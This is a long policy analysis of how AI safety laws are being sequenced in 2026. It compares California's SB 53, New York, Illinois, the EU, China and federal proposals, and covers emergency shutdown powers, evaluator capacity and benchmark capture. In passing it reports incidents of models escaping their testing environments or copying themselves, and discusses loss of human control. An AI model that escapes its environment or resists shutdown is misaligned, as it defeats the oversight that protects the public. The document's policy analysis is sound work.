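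A real gap might be smaller, because Congress could copy SB 53's definitions and penalties into federal law, and these could bind at once. Khan considers transparency rules the easiest part of the plan to start, because companies already publish safety frameworks that lawmakers could use as a template. But Congress can't copy a way to measure recursive self-improvement or the loss of human control over a model, because there is no accepted one. If Congress did copy SB 53, preemption would do the most damage by blocking rules that states had not passed yet. A state that discovered a new danger in the second year could not act on it, and CAISI might not be able to either.

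Other attempts to displace state rules have been blunter. In 2025 Republicans proposed barring states from regulating AI for ten years, according to Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025). That December, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, as The Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026) reports. The order also called for national standards, but a lawsuit can succeed whether or not those standards exist. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks Congress is now unlikely to override California's rules because voters have turned against AI. If he is right, the states have some time before Congress overrides their rules, though they could lose it if public opinion changes.

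### When the agency can't do its job

The best American example of an agency holding up a rule is the cyber-reporting law of 2022. Congress left an agency to define which companies and attacks the law covered, and four years later the definition was still unsettled. Khan thinks the definition matters more than the duty to report, because one that is too broad gives officials too many trivial reports and one that is too narrow produces hardly any. A working rule also needs a deadline, a named recipient for the reports and a promise about their confidentiality.

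California made the opposite choice with SB 53. Legislators wrote the definition themselves, and the duty took effect within months, but the definition was too narrow. That was still a better mistake than the federal one, because the narrow duty catches some incidents and legislators can widen it, while the federal duty had caught none. A legislature can get most of the advantages of both approaches by writing a short definition that applies from the first day until the agency replaces it, however long that takes.

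CAISI's evaluations are a harder case, because a legislature cannot write a stopgap evaluation. Khan says the evaluation duty would bind only as far as CAISI could keep up with the companies' releases. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each team needs 30 days to evaluate a model, and the legal deadline is 45 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, the teams will have finished only two evaluations by day 45, and the other three developers may release models that the government has not finished testing. A developer that expected a bad result would have a reason to submit its model when the queue was longest.

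The FDA had the same problem with the 60-day limit in the 1938 medicines law. Khan suggests a time-limited extension. In the example, one 45-day extension would let CAISI finish all five evaluations. Two developers would wait 15 days longer than under OpenAI's rule and one would wait 45 days longer, which is a real drawback if the model helps hospitals or defends networks. There would be much less delay with four teams.

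Additional teams need money and, above all, people. Khan reports that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks the main constraints would be paying experts whom AI companies also want to hire and building secure facilities for classified work. She expects computing power to be a smaller problem, since testing a model takes far less of it than training one. California may also struggle to find experts, because Wiblin says there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every leading company in depth.

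Khan also questions why private auditors should do so much of the work. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many products for officials to check, but only about five companies build the most advanced models. Government staff could probably start sooner, and no company would be paying them. She accepts that a mixed system may make sense if the number of models grows.

The evaluator also cannot block a release, and more money would not fix that. For most harms, Khan thinks it may be enough to publish the findings and make companies pay for damage. That is not enough for the worst harms, because a payment afterwards does not undo a catastrophe. She recognises a benefit in OpenAI's approach, which keeps a single government censor from controlling what companies release to the public, but it also removes the only power to block a release. Federal agencies could partly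 make up for this by refusing to buy models that have not passed a recognised evaluation. The blueprint includes this measure, and the government could adopt it without new powers, but only after somebody has produced the evaluation.

### When companies write the tests

A safety floor consists of a few plain rules that legislators can write and journalists can understand. A mature institution depends much more on technical tests, which few people outside the companies understand well, so the handover can give the companies more influence even if nobody behaves badly.

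Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any model that completes more than half of a set of dangerous tasks. The first set has 100 tasks, and a new model completes 60, so the safeguards apply. Engineers from the company that developed the model then help the agency improve the test by adding 40 harder tasks, and the model completes none of them. It now scores 60 out of 140, or 43 per cent, so the safeguards no longer apply, even though neither the law nor the model has changed. The engineers may have had good scientific reasons for adding the tasks.

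Khan sees this danger in OpenAI's plan for measuring recursive self-improvement. CAISI would formally write the methods, but it would develop them with the companies, using measurements they supplied. She thinks this would give the companies more lasting influence than any clause in the statute, because whoever defines the benchmark "defines what counts as dangerous".

CAISI can't avoid the problem by keeping its distance from AI developers, because most of the relevant experts work or have worked for them. The report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues shows how developers and government draw on the same small group of people. According to its notes on its 18 writers and advisers, one now works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI, and a third at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports. These job moves aren't improper, but a regulator whose staff make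 similar moves needs rules about them.

The usual rules are cooling-off periods between jobs and a ban on officials working on matters that affect a former employer. Khan recommends that the agency publish its testing methods, have independent researchers check them, and keep the final say over what the tests contain. In the example, an outside researcher could have noticed that the threshold should fall when the test gets harder.

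Private auditors face a similar pressure. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, which decide whether to keep working with them. CalMatters reports that the state's expert panel wants California to license auditors, and to consider having officials assign them to companies. Assigning auditors would address an old problem, since steamboat captains could also pick their own inspectors.

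### Emergency powers before there is an agency

The remedies so far mostly give the government more power. Someone who shares Locke's fear of unchecked rulers could object that setting safety rules before building oversight institutions gives officials power before it makes them accountable. This objection applies to a power to switch off a company's product, but hardly to a duty to report accidents.

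California's Government Operations Agency proposed such a power in November 2026, in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. State officials do not have the power now, and the legislature would have to create it. Based on UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* and other press accounts, it would work as follows:

1. The developer has the first responsibility for containing a dangerous model. The state steps in only if the developer can't or won't.
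2. Officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans will lose control of the model.
3. The order takes effect immediately. The developer can challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction, but must obey in the meantime.
4. Officials must choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that a complete shutdown is meant to be the last resort.
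5. Officials must withdraw the order once the imminent danger has passed.
6. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates what happened and updates its safety guidance.

The third step is the most obvious threat to liberty, because the punishment in effect comes before the hearing. But a model that is copying itself to other computers may finish before a judge can review the case. American law has long accepted this kind of reasoning. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten poultry without a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards if the food turned out to be sound. However, it is much harder to tell whether a model is about to escape than whether poultry is rotten.

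Suppose a three-day shutdown of an AI model costs a company and its users $300 million, and the feared disaster would cost $100 billion. If the shutdown were certain to prevent the disaster, it would be worth ordering whenever the chance of disaster was above 0.3 per cent. An official reasoning this way would switch models off on very weak evidence, and one with a grudge against a company could nearly always find that much. Requiring compelling evidence protects companies and their users from such officials, but it also means that the state will sometimes fail to act when it should. If the legislature chose a weaker word, such as "credible", officials would have much more power to order shutdowns.

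The fourth step can make this choice less stark. Cutting a model's internet access for an hour is far less disruptive than shutting it down for three days, so the law could allow the milder measure on weaker evidence. Officials would then have an option between ignoring an early warning and shutting the model down.

The phrase "loss of human control" is harder to defend. State law already defines a catastrophe by deaths and money, but Khan says there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. The phrase might also be very broad. The governor's announcement, as printed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. If each one counted as a serious risk of losing control, use of an emergency power could become routine. A short list of events would meet Locke's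 demand for settled rules much better. It could include a model running on a computer where its developer did not put it, or continuing to act after its developer has told it to stop.

The duty to withdraw the order has a weakness too, because the officials who gave the order may also decide when the danger has passed. If the order expired after 72 hours unless a judge extended it, ending it would not depend on their willingness to admit a mistake. The investigation afterwards would also be more convincing if a different office carried it out, as eventually became the practice for American air crashes.

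With those changes, the limits would answer most of the objection. California already has working courts, an opposition and a free press, so officials would be accountable for an order from the first day, even if the specialist agency were years away. The courts' lack of expertise is a bigger problem than any lack of power. A judge who must decide within days whether a milder measure would have worked needs an independent expert, and the legislature could fund a small panel of them in advance. Companies will challenge the law in court in any case. Wiblin expects them to argue that the shutdown power violates due process and that California is restricting speech or regulating beyond its borders.

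Without interim rules, a government won't necessarily leave companies alone, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. Officials who believe a catastrophe is coming will probably find some way to act, and citizens are likely to be safer if a law already sets out when those officials must stop.

According to Al Bayan, the California report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable. The power to disable a model is therefore much more useful before a company publishes the model's weights than after.

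### Tying the floor to what replaces it

Legislators have several ways to connect an interim rule to its successor.

| Device | What it does | What it helps to prevent | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sunset clause | Ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it | Interim rules that never end | A useful rule lapses, or lawmakers renew a bad one out of habit |
| Scheduled review | Makes somebody report by a set date on how the rule is working | Rules that fall behind the technology | Lawmakers ignore the report |
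| Funding trigger | Starts a duty only when the budget pays for it | Duties that the agency can't perform | Opponents block the duty by withholding the money |
| Conditional preemption | Keeps state law in force until the federal system works | A gap between the two | People disagree about whether the federal system works |

A sunset clause worked well in one of the cases described earlier. England's printing act of 1662 needed regular renewal, so Parliament could end censorship in 1695 by letting the act lapse, and nobody had to win a vote to abolish it.

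An expiry date is dangerous in a safety rule. In 2006 Congress authorised interim security rules for American chemical plants, to last three years. It never created a permanent system and kept extending the temporary one instead. In 2023 the House voted overwhelmingly for another extension, but the Senate did not act, and the authority lapsed that July. Inspectors could no longer make the plants guard their chemicals against terrorists. The interim rules had lasted more than sixteen years instead of three, and still ended with nothing to replace them.

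These cases suggest using sunset clauses for rules that mainly restrict people, such as emergency powers and crude limits on size. Rules that mainly produce information or guard against theft should stay in force until a binding replacement takes effect, because keeping them a few years too long does little harm.

Scheduled reviews are safer but weaker. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year based on new technology, public input and international standards, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). This is sensible for a law that will date quickly. But the steamboat inspectors also recommended changes repeatedly, and Congress passed none of them before the Civil War. Reviews would be more effective if the legislature had to vote on their recommendations within, say, 90 days.

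In the California Legislature's text of SB 1047, which was vetoed, the provisions for a public computing cluster called CalCompute would take effect only if a budget act paid for them. This kind of funding trigger spares officials from a duty they can't afford, but it also lets anyone who controls the budget cancel the duty quietly. It is tolerable for a research cluster but would be a bad mistake for a safety floor. Even for an agency's later duties, it works better with funding that doesn't depend on a yearly vote. A fixed date is harder to evade because everybody will know if officials miss it. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that in September 2026 the governor ordered officials to publish the criteria for licensing independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027.

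Conditional preemption would answer Khan's main criticism of OpenAI's plan. Congress did something similar in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which lets a state regulate any workplace hazard for which no federal standard is in effect. An AI law could treat each duty separately. Federal law would preempt state reporting rules once federal reporting began, and state testing rules once CAISI had published its methods and evaluated, say, ten models on time. A court could check both conditions. Companies would temporarily have to follow two sets of rules, which Lehane wants to avoid, but the cost would be moderate if the states kept their laws as similar as he recommends.

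Making preemption wait for CAISI also gives every company that dislikes the patchwork of state laws a reason to lobby for CAISI's budget. If preemption came first, those companies would get their single set of rules immediately and have no further reason to care whether CAISI succeeds. Missed deadlines affect incentives in the same way. A developer gains from a slow evaluator if it may proceed once the deadline passes, but loses if it must wait for the evaluation to finish.

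The FDA's history supports this. Once the 1962 law made drug companies wait for approval, slow reviews cost them money. In 1992 the companies accepted a law that charged them fees to hire more reviewers, and reviews became faster. Critics have since complained that the agency depends too much on the companies' money, and a company that wants a faster regulator doesn't necessarily want a stricter one. But the companies helped pay for a stronger institution, which Carothers's autocrats almost never do.

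The legislature can therefore partly control whether the fourth premise holds. Interim safety rules are unlikely to hinder the institution that follows if their useful parts stay in force until better rules become binding, and if the companies that must obey them are worse off when the institution is delayed.

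## Which order AI law is taking

Chatbots already had hundreds of millions of users when the first American law on the most capable AI models took effect in January 2026. For AI as a whole, most governments have let deployment come before rules, as happened with the steamboat. But companies replace their best models every few months, and each new model may be dangerous in ways the last one was not. A law passed now can take effect before the next model comes out, so lawmakers still have some choice about the order.

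The table shows what each of the main regimes made binding first, as of early December 2026.

| Regime | What binds first | What comes later | Closest order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Safety plans and incident reports, from January 2026 | Criteria for approved auditors, due in May 2027 | Floor first |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties, from January 2027 | A working oversight office | Floor first |
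| Illinois, SB 315 | A ban on false safety statements, from January 2027 | Safety plans, incident reports and yearly audits, from January 2028 | Floor first, though the floor is very low for a year |
| EU, general-purpose models | Duties to test models and reduce risks, from August 2025 | Powers to enforce those duties, from August 2026 | Floor first |
| EU, high-risk uses | Few specific duties | Detailed duties, postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Institution first, with sales allowed meanwhile |
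| China | Security assessment and filing before public release, from August 2023 | More detailed standards | Floor first, enforced by an existing agency |
| US federal government | Voluntary commitments | Whatever Congress passes | Deployment first |

### Three states that began with disclosure

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A developer has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders will see only a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies.

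The law leaves the level of safety to each company, much as American meat processors choose their own limits. John Bailey defends this approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute. He thinks lawmakers should begin by requiring transparency, because detailed rules would soon fall behind the technology. California responds to the evidence dilemma by requiring disclosure. The hope, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, is that this will supply the information that later policy needs.

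A company can, however, write one plan for the state and another for itself. The blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. The plan the state can enforce may therefore be the weaker one. This isn't proof of bad faith, since a company may reasonably put in a legal filing only what it is sure it can do.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments. The final version has no such ban and is much closer to SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The ban would have failed the four-part test because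 a court would have had to decide how dangerous a model was. Dropping it made the law easier to enforce but removed the part that could have kept a dangerous model off the market.

Illinois passed the first American law to require audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, but most of it takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. An independent auditor will then check every year whether each large developer is following its own safety plan, so a company whose plan promises very little should pass if it follows that plan. A bill in Massachusetts would instead require independent evaluations of the models every four months. Ya Libnan's *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026) reports that Anthropic supports the bill and OpenAI supports a narrower version.

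The Illinois fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, are small for companies of this size. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 11 minutes. If the company expected prosecutors to find one hidden incident in four, a $1 million fine would deter it only when hiding the incident saved less than $250,000. Bad publicity probably deters these companies more than the fines do.

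California has instead started with the auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state approve independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, and they must keep their reports for ten years. From 2029 they must register before selling any audit covered by the law.

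But neither law requires an AI developer to have an audit. The main incentive to have one is that a court may treat it as relevant, though not conclusive, if somebody sues the company over harm from its model. Illinois therefore requires audits but has no approved auditors, so companies there may struggle to find competent ones in 2028. California will have approved auditors, but they may not get enough work to become competent because nobody has to hire them. Each state would do better with both an audit requirement and a system for approving auditors.

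### Europe's two timetables

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models and particular uses of AI. Since August 2025, companies that release the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This is a tenth of the American states' threshold, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes, so it covers more models.

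For the first year, the European Commission could not fine a company that ignored these duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion.

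Nobody could enforce Europe's minimum rules during that year, so they were hardly binding. But companies knew when enforcement would begin, and no official could delay it by underfunding the regulator. The year also gave the Commission's AI Office time to recruit, and companies time to adapt to a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. This is a reasonable way to introduce minimum rules if the technology is unlikely to cause a disaster before enforcement begins.

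The rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, have been delayed. Most were due to apply in August 2026, with another year for AI built into products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them. Its official reasons were that the technical standards were late, that companies lacked guidance and other compliance tools, and that many member states had been slow to designate the authorities and testing bodies that would apply the rules. In 2023 the Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to finish the standards by April 2025. The amended law moves the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028.

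The missing standards matter because the act often states its duties in general terms, such as requiring an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply, but without one, the company and the regulator have to guess what a court would accept. The act's bans, including one on certain kinds of social scoring, needed no standards and took effect on schedule in February 2025. The delay therefore supports the distinction between rules that lawmakers can state now and rules that depend on an institution's technical work.

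It also suited companies that wanted more time for other reasons. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Civil liberties groups objected that people would go unprotected while companies used the systems on them. Both sides have a point. A badly defined duty is expensive to obey, but waiting until 2027 for a clearer one doesn't help someone who has been refused a job by faulty software.

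### China's filing system

China acted earliest, with Interim Measures for generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. Baidu opened its chatbot to the general public about two weeks later. If a generative AI service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering it to the Chinese public. In practice the regulator can test the model and refuse the filing, so the system works much like licensing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing.

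The government has since added to the measures without replacing them. Under a technical document from February 2024, now the basis of a national standard, developers should test a service with at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable, and the service must refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate list of questions it should refuse. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025, and the Cybersecurity Law has mentioned AI since an amendment took effect in January 2026.

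Judging by dates alone, this is the clearest case of safety rules coming before oversight institutions. China could do this partly because it already had a regulator. The Cyberspace Administration had policed the Chinese internet for years and could apply familiar methods to a new product.

The floor's requirements are less reassuring. The measures forbid material that discriminates or invades privacy, but they also forbid material that undermines state power or the socialist system. A chatbot could pass because it is politically cautious and still be good at breaking into computers. The measures also exempt models that a company or laboratory uses without offering them to the public, so they would not cover a private test like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. England's printing act of 1662 also required approval before publication and served largely to protect the government.

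### Promises in Washington

The US federal government has relied on voluntary measures. According to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2026 adopts a voluntary standard for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. In September, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists several bipartisan bills that would make such measures mandatory, but none had become law by late November.

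The administration has been firmer with the states. Trump's order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue them and told the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counts 29 states that had passed AI laws by July 2026, compared with 39 a year earlier. The number of laws fell by a smaller share, from 121 to 109. Federal pressure may have discouraged some states, though Brennen finds no simple pattern by party or by the amount of broadband money at stake.

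Voluntary rules did not protect Anthropic from government intervention. The company suspended two models on 12 June 2026 because of export control restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Congress wrote the export laws mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, and they don't specify what a developer must do to make a model safe enough to release.

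### Proposals to move faster

The incidents of 2026 persuaded many people that disclosure was not enough. Their proposals differ in how much they would make binding immediately.

| Proposal | What could bind at once | What needs a new or stronger institution | A common objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's November report | Faster incident reports, shutdown drills, wider whistleblower protection | State safety standards, licensed auditors, limits on AI that builds AI | One state would be setting rules for the whole country |
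| Anthropic's June framework | Tests, published results, security programmes | Competent evaluators, a power to block models | It could entrench large companies |
| Anthropic's October draft bill | Tests, incident reports, court orders to halt a model | Registered evaluators | It acts too late and overrides state laws |
| Senate draft | A duty of care | Government testing, a power to block models | It overrides state laws |
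| Amodei's five principles | Written risk assessments, a waiting period | Safety thresholds, a power to block models | AI would still advance too fast |
| Casar and Sanders ban | A pause in advanced AI development | The regulations that would end the pause | Other countries would carry on |

California's November report recommends some rules that could start soon and others that could not. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, it recommends that developers report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and demonstrate that they can shut their models down. It also recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. A legislature could enact all of these rules without first building an agency, and existing officials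 could check compliance with most of them.

The report's larger aim is for the state, rather than the companies, to set the baseline standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Licensed auditors would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. But nobody has written the standards yet, and the state's criteria for approving verification organisations aren't due until May 2027. If the legislature made these tests compulsory next spring, companies would have no approved tester to use.

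Newsom wants to shorten this gap by starting the administrative work before the bills pass. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the November report. Senator Josh Becker's bill would regulate the pace of AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney's would set safety standards and require evaluations. On 1 December Newsom said he would sign an order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for such laws.

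Preparing agencies before the bills pass helps the institution mature sooner, with little risk. An agency can recruit staff, draft forms and test procedures without any new power over companies. If the legislature rejects the bills, the state loses some months of work. The agencies might also prepare for one version of a law and then resist changes to it, but a few weeks of preparation are unlikely to give them much of a stake in that version.

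Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to call a special session of the legislature to pass the bills quickly. Becerra has promised to move fast on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed Newsom's similar order in September because it only asked experts to study the issues (KALW's *Some AI experts argue Newsom executive order falls short on oversight* (2026)). But that order also brought some auditing deadlines forward by about a year, and the study led to the November report.

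In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government be able to block or deter models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These companies would have to test their models, publish the results, secure their systems and hire an independent evaluator. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers could begin with lighter rules and tighten them as models improve and evaluators gain experience, which is close to setting safety rules first and building oversight institutions later.

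The draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October is more cautious. A judge in Washington, DC, could halt a model if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could ask for the order, and no other department or agency could suspend a model. CNA reports that companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result.

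Requiring a judge's order protects against arbitrary officials, but the word "imminent" is harder to defend. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus in about 18 months. On the day of release, the harm would be foreseeable but hardly imminent, so the department might have no case. A year later it might have one, but if the company had published the model's weights, a court order could no longer retrieve them.

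The draft's power to halt models is weaker than the June framework's, partly because the dangers that would justify a halt don't include automated AI research, one of the framework's four catastrophic risks. The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although in June Anthropic opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework.

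**Bills in Congress.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require independent audits, require critical incidents to be reported within 24 hours, create a uniform national standard, and let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. An earlier discussion draft by the same members would have overridden certain state laws for only three years. Such a time limit is useful because states would automatically regain their powers if the federal system worked poorly.

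Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Its text had not been published as of mid-September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), but aides described a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could appeal to a federal court.

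Courts regularly apply duties of care, and one for AI developers could take effect immediately. But judges usually decide whether someone was careless by looking at what careful people in the same trade do. Only a few companies build frontier models, and their experts disagree about what is safe, so the duty might mean little until a regulator or a series of lawsuits established what it requires. The main dispute in the negotiations was over who should run the safety tests.

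**Amodei's five principles.** On 30 November the head of Anthropic asked for much more than his company's draft bill does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the overall pace of the frontier. Under the proposal, as Common Dreams summarises it, companies would assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. A company would have to reach certain safety thresholds before developing more advanced models.

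He wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states may exceed, and he doesn't think complying with it should protect a company from lawsuits. His company has already tried some of the ideas. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had employee-like access to new Claude models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi warns that such access tends to fall short of what companies promised, because even well-meaning companies have intellectual property to protect.

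The speed limit is the most original of the five. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. If AI systems could one day produce a better successor in 30 days, they could go through about 12 generations a year without a waiting period. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would reduce this to about eight, a 60-day wait to four, and a 90-day wait to three. Even if building a successor took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year.

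The calculation assumes that each generation depends on the newest model, but older models could keep working on the next one during the wait. The rule also limits the number of generations, not how much each one improves, so four enormous improvements would be legal. Still, a legislature could write this rule now if it used computing power or a similar measure to decide which models count as new and more capable. A court could check the dates from a company's records. The agency would need to understand the models to extend the wait, but the first 90 days would not depend on the agency.

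In September Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, and would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The pause is a strict version of putting institutions first, like forbidding ammonia machines until the regulator is ready. It would give AI companies a strong reason to want regulation quickly, but it would also give people who oppose AI altogether a reason to block the regulation.

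Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. Whether he is right depends mostly on whether other governments would also agree to stop, which the bill can't guarantee. A more basic difficulty with the permanent ban is that somebody would have to decide when a model had reached the ban's threshold, since a model may be better than any human at mathematics and worse than a child at other tasks.

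A ballot measure proposed in California would have created an independent commission with authority over companies that do substantial frontier AI research in the state (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Such a commission could become the mature institution that the other proposals lack, but creating one doesn't by itself give companies rules to follow while it gets ready.

### The objections

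Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, fears that the largest companies are writing rules that will protect them from competitors. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complains that Amodei spends pages on how to make AI trustworthy but none on how to make the officials who would control it trustworthy. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* had predicted such accusations when the June framework appeared.

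The companies' behaviour somewhat supports the suspicion. OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). A year later OpenAI endorsed the similar law in Illinois, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed California's two auditing laws. Companies may have found that these rules burden them little, or they may now prefer a few similar state laws to fifty different ones.

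But small companies are mostly exempt. The Illinois law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic's proposals have similar limits. A start-up therefore has little reason to complain that these rules keep it out of the market, although it may worry about having to comply as it grows. The computing threshold will also cover more companies over time. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Unless the threshold is updated, it could eventually burden ordinary businesses.

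Le Pogam's complaint about officials and Locke's about unchecked rulers both apply to a broad power to block models, but hardly to a reporting deadline or a fixed waiting period.

Other critics accept some disclosure but don't want the government to control development or stop a product before it has done harm. The policy analyst Dean Ball makes a careful case for this view in *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional in October 2025. It proposes that large developers disclose how they evaluate and reduce serious risks, and that courts deal with actual harm under the common law. It would also bar states from passing several kinds of AI law for three years while everyone learned more. CCIA, an association of technology companies, similarly argues that compulsory audits would add inflexible costs without making anyone safer.

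The courts are already testing part of Ball's argument. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, companies will have a strong reason to run dangerous tests more carefully, without a new regulator. But a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe, and Ball was writing nine months before the Hugging Face intrusion, when the case for waiting three years was stronger.

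At least as many critics want more regulation. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety non-profit CivAI, thinks Amodei's waiting periods would still let the industry get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, likes many of Amodei's ideas but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. In October he called the company's draft bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. By the end of November he was complaining that it was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported, and that it did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, so Bullock suggests that somebody write the bill the essay describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

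Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, make the most fundamental criticism. They argue that nobody can yet reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one at a time would let companies keep acting dangerously with official approval. If they are right, a licence could be worse than no licence, because customers and legislators would relax. The 1838 steamboat act had this fault, since passengers could infer very little from a certificate that the boilers were "sound and fit for use" about whether they would explode. A duty to report accidents or demonstrate a shutdown carries less risk of false reassurance, as long as nobody presents compliance as proof that the model is safe.
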